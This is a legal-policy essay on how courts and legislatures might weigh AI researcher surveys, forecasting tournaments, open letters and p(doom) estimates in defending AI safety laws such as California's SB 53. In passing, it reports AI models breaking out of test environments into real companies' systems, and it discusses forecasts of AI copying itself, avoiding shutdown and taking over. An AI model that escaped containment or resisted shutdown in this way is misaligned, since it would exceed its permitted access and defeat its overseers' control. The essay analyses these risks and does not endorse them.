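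In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of the 1,345 participants who rated 11 worrying scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Many researchers in the survey gave extinction a chance of 5 percent or more but still ranked everyday harms first.

The UCL result is some evidence that researchers' estimates are tentative, and much weaker evidence that they consider the risk negligible. Skeptics can reasonably argue that anyone who firmly believed in a 5 percent chance of extinction would worry about little else, given the expected death toll, and people's estimates do change easily with the wording of the question. But people often don't worry about risks in proportion to the expected harm. Americans have a lifetime chance of roughly 1 percent of dying in a car crash, and few would name it as their greatest fear.

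California's lawyer would tell the court that 2,778 researchers from the field's leading venues took part in the survey, and that at least half of those who answered each question gave a 5 percent or greater chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The developer's lawyer would say that when thousands of researchers could name any worry, more than 96 percent named something other than existential risk. She could add that 87 percent of the UCL participants thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and that in the 2023 survey, 55 percent of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

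The better evidence for California's SB 53 may be survey answers about risks other than extinction, since the law covers much smaller disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Malicious use also topped the UCL list. Neither result is a probability, and "malicious use" includes much that SB 53 does not cover, but both are closer to what the law covers than any estimate of extinction risk is.

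### How the choice of participants changes the answer

In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled the people who planned to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged widely, from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The organizers described the group as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety but acknowledged that it was self-selected. The poll is therefore good evidence of what safety specialists believe, but not of what AI researchers in general believe.

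A poll at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 produced a still higher figure. Kestin and Soares asked the audience a version of the 2023 question that assumed companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Soares, who had co-written a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, gave the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after it, the median rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. Of the ten self-described experts on the subject, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

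Similar questions produced medians of 5 percent among conference authors, 25 percent among safety leaders and about 50 percent in an audience for a talk on extinction. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered, although the wording and dates differed too. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of the wider field, by other researchers, that found a lower median of 2 percent for extremely bad outcomes.

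*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers disasters closer to those legislators have in mind. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer repeatedly and can revise their answers after seeing the group's earlier responses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous capabilities and a combined category of weapons and cyberattacks.

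That study should interest a state because it addresses both the danger and whether precautions would help. But some of the numbers look too high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more such catastrophes within five years would be at least 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but a developer's lawyer would certainly present this calculation in court. The list also includes inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, which SB 53 does not address.

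### The tests courts apply to surveys

Judges see surveys most often in trademark cases, where companies use them to show whether shoppers confuse two brands. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges from the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies, has a chapter on evaluating them. The chapter advises judges to ask whether the researchers chose the right population, whether the sample represents it, whether people who did not respond might differ from those who did, and whether the questions were clear and neutral.

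| Test | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI papers, including people who apply AI in other fields | Mostly authors at one AI conference, plus students and safety researchers |
| Sample | Everyone with a working address | Randomly selected authors | Partly personal contacts |
| Responses | 15% | 4% analyzed, though 7.6% started | About 10% |
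| Check on people who did not respond | Compared their careers and demographics | None reported | None reported |
| Questions | Precise, but they suggest a particular disaster | Open, but allow only one worry | Agreement or disagreement with set statements |

The survey by Grace and colleagues is strongest in its sampling and its checks for bias. It is harder to decide whom they should have surveyed. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that they left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A developer might object that researchers who publish at AI conferences know little about viruses or cyberattacks, and a court interested in biological weapons would learn more from biologists.

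UCL's question is more neutral because it does not mention any particular harm. However, a court cannot use researchers' answers about what worries them most to determine how many consider catastrophe a serious possibility. The 2023 questions are more relevant to that issue but also more leading.

The manual also warns that people may guess if they cannot say they have no opinion. In the 2023 survey, participants could skip almost every question but had to answer the one on long-run outcomes before continuing. Some of its 2,704 answers are therefore probably guesses from people who would have preferred not to give a number.

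Flaws like these would rarely keep a survey out of court. In *Clicks Billiards v. Sixshooters* (2001), a dispute over the look of pool halls, the Ninth Circuit held that objections to a survey's method normally affect how much weight the survey deserves, not whether a jury may see it. Legislatures have even more freedom to consider such surveys, because the rules of evidence do not bind them.

Supreme Court justices have nevertheless used the manual to criticize polls in a constitutional case. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the majority held that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities and cited opinion polls as further evidence of a national consensus. Chief Justice William Rehnquist cited the manual, among other works, in his dissent and objected that the Court knew too little about how the pollsters had chosen their samples and worded questions. A state that cites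 a survey of AI researchers should put the full questionnaire and methods into the record along with the headline number.

### When a belief counts as evidence

In a trademark case, the court has to decide what shoppers believe, so a sound survey showing that they confuse two brands proves confusion. The polls in *Atkins* had a similar role, since the majority was looking for a consensus. A survey of AI researchers cannot prove a danger in this way, because whether AI will cause a catastrophe does not depend on what researchers believe. Their opinions are only as good as the evidence and reasoning behind them.

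Some legal questions depend on what experts believe. The 2023 survey would help a state defend its forecast as reasonable under *Turner*, because it shows that concern extends well beyond a few activists to researchers who had barely considered the subject. Answers ranged from near zero to very high, which would also support a legislative finding that researchers are divided. However, a developer could cite the same range to challenge a required warning under the *Zauderer* test.

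Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove the danger itself, and counting researchers would probably help it no more than counting psychologists did in *Brown*. Dietterich doubts that most participants in the 2023 survey analyzed the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. A state could call some of them as witnesses to explain their reasons, which the other side's experts could then challenge.

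## Forecasting tournaments and the record of past AI forecasts

Unlike the researchers in the 2023 survey, participants in a forecasting tournament compete for prizes and have to explain their forecasts, read other people's reasons and revise. The organizers can score each forecast once the date it covers has passed. Tournament forecasts should therefore be better evidence than survey answers, at least for the near future, where they can be checked.

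### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people can predict better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. Discussion seems to improve short-run forecasts. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

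Organizers cannot wait until 2100 to award a prize. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, explains that they used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted best scored highest. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it measures how well they know other forecasters' opinions, which may be wrong.

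| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so replacing a few of them could have changed their median considerably.

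Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts. The expert figure comes from only five people, which weakens the case a developer's lawyer might make that these are the tournament's most reliable forecasts. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting one another better, and Hadshar suggests that this could simply reflect a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts.

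The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their forecasts much, although they had incentives to persuade each other. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might find many ways to do it and would need to succeed only once.

Some participants gave low estimates because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully, which weakens the forecasts as evidence against regulation. If a developer cites the 0.38 percent estimate to show that a law is unnecessary, that estimate may be low partly because forecasters expected such laws to exist.

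The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They apparently believed that AI risk was getting too little attention for its size. A state could cite this to show that even skeptical forecasters favor some precautions, though funding research is a much weaker measure than restricting companies.

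### A longer debate between opposing sides

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed, a method known as adversarial collaboration.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed its long-run estimates. At the end, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at about 20 percent. The two sides were much closer on the chance of very bad outcomes, including extinction and a major fall in population, over the next thousand years. The median was 30 percent among skeptics and 40 percent among concerned participants. Most of the skeptics therefore thought the danger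 was real but expected it to take much longer to arrive, which is a respectable reason for a legislature to wait.

The two sides agreed that some early signs would matter, including whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so tests of that ability would be useful evidence to both sides in a lawsuit.

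Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributed part of the remaining dispute to different beliefs about who bears the burden of proof. More debate is unlikely to resolve that difference. In court, however, the standard of review assigns the burden, so a judge can decide a case even though the forecasters still disagree.

### The expert panel and its newest results

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. FRI can therefore track how opinions change and score forecasts as they come due. The panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk.

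The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity was 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12 percent by 2100 on a similar question. The newer panel consists of different people and includes economists, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

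The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

The most useful question for legislation was about a much smaller disaster than extinction, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. Superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they were slightly more worried about this kind of event. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. Combining the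 medians gives roughly a one-in-three chance by then.

This threshold resembles the one in SB 53, although SB 53 requires only $1 billion in damage and counts only certain kinds of incident. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks, which the law can cover, or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which it might not. Anyone who quotes the 62 percent in a brief should say that part of it reflects accidents outside the statute.

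The panel also made some forecasts that extended existing trends, the type that succeeded for Congress in *Turner*. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Much of this would be fraud, which SB 53 does not address, but the forecast would help a state defend a law on AI-assisted scams.

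LEAP's questions can be hard to interpret. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that one earlier question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario of AI progress, and that participants probably read it as asking how likely each scenario was. FRI corrected its description of the question but said its main findings were unaffected.

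### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The percentages below are the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
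| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though the results surprised them too. Across all the short-run questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

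More recent AI forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

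Todd chose which predictions to score, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in the result. But he also criticizes his own forecasts, including one that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September.

Other forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. On the math benchmark FrontierMath, for example, the median prediction was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were clearly wrong only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than they expected. A state worried about cyberattacks would have reason to include the Cybench result in its legislative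 record.

A legislature can fairly conclude from this history that AI may improve faster than experts predict. That conclusion supports acting before the full harm occurs, which *Turner* permits. It also weakens a developer's claim that dangerous abilities are decades away, if that claim rests only on expert forecasts.

### From capability to catastrophe

Someone who predicted AI's test scores perfectly could still be wrong about catastrophe. Forecasting extinction also requires judging whether advanced AI would have harmful goals, whether people would give it control of important systems, and whether they could stop it. Test scores provide little evidence about any of these questions.

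Todd's own results are a reason to be cautious about inferring AI's consequences from its abilities. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though it became much more capable than they predicted.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress give some reason to raise their estimates of danger. After the 2022 tournament, 78 of them answered a follow-up survey. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent, which rose to 1 percent when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median in the same survey rose from 2 to 6 percent. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, then, faster progress would more than quadruple the risk, but their estimate would still be well below the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update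 Their AI Timelines* shows that the two groups have since come to nearly agree on timing, with superforecasters now expecting human-level AI slightly sooner than experts do.

FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a court cannot use the accuracy scores to choose between the more worried and less worried participants.

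AI forecasting systems complicate the choice further. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems on short-run questions, but the margin was not statistically significant. If skill at such questions carried over to forecasting catastrophes, these systems should roughly agree with superforecasters. But when FRI asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, their median was 12.3 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 2.13 percent in 2022. The dates and wording differ, and the models learned from what people have written about AI risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that researchers still need to learn how the systems' success declines on less traditional questions.

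### Why a quiet decade would settle little

Forecasters earn a reputation for accuracy by being well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, and notes that calibration is a property of groups of forecasts and does not make any single one certain. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

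Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the lower estimates only slightly. If the risk is the same every year for the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, and the total risk is P, the chance of getting through any one decade without a catastrophe is (1 − P)^(10/74). That chance is 99.95 percent under a forecast of 0.4 percent by 2100 and 99.59 percent under a forecast of 3 percent, so both forecasters would expect a decade without a catastrophe. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible would, after such a decade, be 50.1 percent confident in the lower one.

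Even a forecast of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 implies a 97 percent chance of a decade without one. If humanity reached 2100 unharmed, that would still be weak evidence about whether the superforecasters or the experts had forecast better, because both groups had considered that outcome at least 97 percent likely.

The calculation changes if the danger is concentrated in a few years, because predictions of imminent disaster are easier to test than predictions about the whole century. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years gives humanity only an 80 percent chance of surviving the decade, so survival would count noticeably against that forecast.

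Scores also tend to overstate the skill of people who predict that nothing unusual will happen. In the tournament's short-run results, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A developer's witness with an excellent record of predicting that disasters will not happen may have deep insight, or may just have applied that rule during a calm period.

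### What a legislature can infer from the disagreement

Superforecasters have a proven skill at forecasting, but nobody has shown that it extends to predicting extinction. AI experts know the technology better and were less surprised by its progress, but they have no record of predicting catastrophes either. A legislature therefore has no sound basis for declaring either group right. It can accurately find that two well-informed groups still disagreed after months of debate, with superforecasters giving a median probability of roughly 0.4 percent for extinction by 2100 and AI experts 3 percent, and that no available score shows which group's forecast is better.

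Pooling the forecasts would not avoid the choice between the two groups. Because 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, a simple pooled median would mostly reflect the superforecasters. The argument for pooling is that FRI found the median of many participants considerably more accurate than a typical individual on short-run questions.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers ask for more than a probability. They should also ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and that it will not. A witness might say 3 percent because good evidence points to a small risk, or because there is hardly any evidence and 3 percent feels about right. A court would have much to examine only in the first case.

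Superforecasters and experts both consider an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage more likely than not by 2050, so legislators may not have to choose between the two groups for a law like SB 53. A legislative finding based on that agreement would be easier to defend than one based on forecasts of extinction.

A law that delays or blocks models would need a fuller record, because the same experts also predict large benefits. In the panel's tenth round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the experts associated rapid progress with more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A developer would cite these forecasts to argue that delay would forgo those benefits, and a state that had relied on the panel's ninth round would have difficulty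 dismissing them.

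## Public statements and individual probability estimates before legislatures

Legislators are more likely to learn what AI experts think from an open letter or a news story than from a survey report. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was calling senators to a briefing the following week on the dangers.

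A state defending an AI law could cite both open letters and individual probability estimates. A signature shows that a person holds an opinion, and an estimate also shows how strongly they hold it, but only if the court knows which event they had in mind.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Representative Ted Lieu and the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe also signed, though their signatures are not scientific evidence. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press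 Release* (2023), the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

Signers of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement accepted that AI could cause extinction and that reducing the risk deserves a high priority, but they endorsed no probability, date, mechanism or law. People with very different estimates could therefore sign it honestly. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, put the risk above 80 percent later that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also signed, would say only that it was more than zero and worth careful research.

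The press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", but the sentence the scientists signed compares priorities, not the size of the risks. A state that quoted the headline in a brief would be attributing to hundreds of scientists a claim they had not made.

The organizers wanted to make it widely known that many experts take extreme risks seriously, and the statement is good evidence that they do. It would easily rebut a claim that only cranks worry about extinction, but it gives a court almost no evidence of how large the danger is or whether a particular law would reduce it.

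### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signature counts published by the Future of Life Institute range from about 71,000 to about 134,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

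Extinction is mentioned only in an introductory paragraph, outside the text they signed, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete. A signer might therefore care mainly about jobs or civil liberties, so this statement is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than the 2023 one, even though its demand is much stronger.

The signers also disagree about what they demanded. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. A legislature that cited the statement in support of a ban would accurately represent the second signer's view but not Russell's.

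The condition about scientific consensus puts the burden of proof on developers, so the prohibition would continue if researchers remained evenly divided. A court applying strict scrutiny to such a ban would instead put the burden on the government, and would strike down the law if researchers were evenly divided.

### What the numbers measure

People often call an individual's estimate of the risk their p(doom). Published figures range from nearly 0 to more than 99 percent, but they refer to different events over different periods.

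| Person and date | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Below 0.01% |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, June 2024 | Existential catastrophe | None given | 10–20%, or over 50% before allowing for other people's views |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
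| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, June 2024 | Superintelligent AI destroys human civilization | 100 years | At least 99.9% |

According to Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, p(doom) typically refers to the probability of human extinction within this century. No row in the table matches that definition exactly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow for recovery, from existential risks, after which humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential risks include permanent loss of control as well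 as extinction. Both thresholds are far higher than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53.

One person's estimate of disaster can more than double depending on which event is being estimated. *My views on "doom"*, an April 2023 essay by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years. A lawyer could accurately quote any of these as Christiano's estimate of disaster.

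Christiano's recent estimates are much more urgent. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He compared that risk to a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he considered a takeover terrible even if everyone survived.

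A week later, in an interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. This is consistent with the lecture, where a 50 percent risk over three years works out to about 21 percent a year if the risk is constant. Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, so a brief should not present his estimate as OpenAI's.

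Hubinger's figure looks similar to Christiano's but describes a worse event over a period ten times as long. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low. It presents the 10 percent as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's widely quoted post. The condition matters to a court because an estimate that assumes nobody adopts safeguards supports a law that requires them. If the estimate already allows for safeguards, such a law may not be enough.

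Reporters often compare numbers that measure different things. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes Hubinger's estimate as close to the 10 percent median that researchers gave for losing control of AI in a 2022 survey. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no ten-year limit.

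### Recent skeptics

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has not become more worried. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That summer, AI models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, cited these incidents as a reason for concern. LeCun blamed the test environments, which he said people had failed to seal properly (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Even if a court verified what the models did, it might not know which explanation to believe.

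The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten humanity's existence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he nevertheless argues that long-running agents with hacking tools and few safety checks can do enormous harm without being superintelligent. He wants companies to stop building them and suggests that Congress might act. In a list of p(doom) figures, his near-dismissal of extinction risk would seem to help a developer, but his full opinion would help a state defend a law against AI cyberattacks.

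In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that humanity might disappear within five years. He still defends Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, since Coxon had worked there for about three years, but he thinks some of Coxon's other claims fall outside Coxon's expertise. Judges also distinguish between an employee's ability to report what colleagues said about a danger and the qualifications needed to estimate it.

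The US government is itself divided. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). If Congress later passed a law based on that warning, lawyers defending it would find it harder to claim the deference that courts give to national security judgments, as in *TikTok*.

### How the warnings reached lawmakers

Several of the best-known warnings to Congress contain no probability. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. When another witness pressed him, Altman said his worst fear was that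 the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

That July, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the same subcommittee a more specific warning. He said there was a "substantial risk" that within two or three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He based this on work his company had done with biosecurity experts. A few months later, on a podcast, he put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The testimony is better evidence for a law on biological weapons, even though it gives no probability, because it identifies a mechanism, a period and a study that others could examine.

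In September 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate subcommittee that many people inside the leading companies thought AI smarter than humans could lead to "literal human extinction". She did not say how likely they thought extinction was.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. According to the bill's findings, AI "may" have the potential to create new threats, including biological and nuclear weapons. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a letter calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks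 and neglected harms that were already demonstrable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and his veto message quoted no probability estimate. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost without considering whether anyone would use them in risky settings, an objection that higher risk estimates would not have answered.

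A year later the legislature wrote into the findings of SB 53 that "there is concern that" advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. This modest finding would be very hard for a developer to disprove, but California would have to prove the size of the danger some other way if a court applied strict scrutiny.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would put much more weight on expert warnings. According to Reason's description in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The ban depends on a system's traits, so officials would not have to estimate the chance of extinction to enforce it. Congress would have to decide, when passing the bill, that the danger justified a ban,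 and anyone challenging the law in court would search the hearings and findings for Congress's reasons. Senators often learn most from private briefings, but a court cannot review a briefing that leaves no public record.

### Why the rules on expert testimony do not bind a legislature

A federal trial judge would have more reason than a senator to reject an unexplained probability, because the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) that federal judges must check whether an expert's scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. They can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method produces errors, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. A personal estimate of the probability of human extinction does badly on all of these criteria. It has no known error rate, and the field has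 no generally accepted method for making such estimates.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is even more relevant. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on a study of infant mice that had been injected with huge doses and developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions. It held that a judge may find too large a gap between the data and the conclusion, and need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's word alone.

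These cases interpret the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials, not hearings in Congress or state legislatures. A legislative witness may speculate, repeat rumors or give an opinion outside their field. Legislators make general policy and answer to voters, so they do not need a judge to screen their witnesses. A court reviewing the law under *Turner* does not exclude material from the legislative record because it would be inadmissible at a jury trial.

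The evidence rules become relevant again if the state calls the same researcher to prove the danger at trial. They matter less at the preliminary injunction stage, where judges usually rely on less formal procedures and less complete evidence, as the Supreme Court observed in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981). A state might therefore use Christiano's estimate to resist a preliminary injunction and later have trouble getting it admitted at trial.

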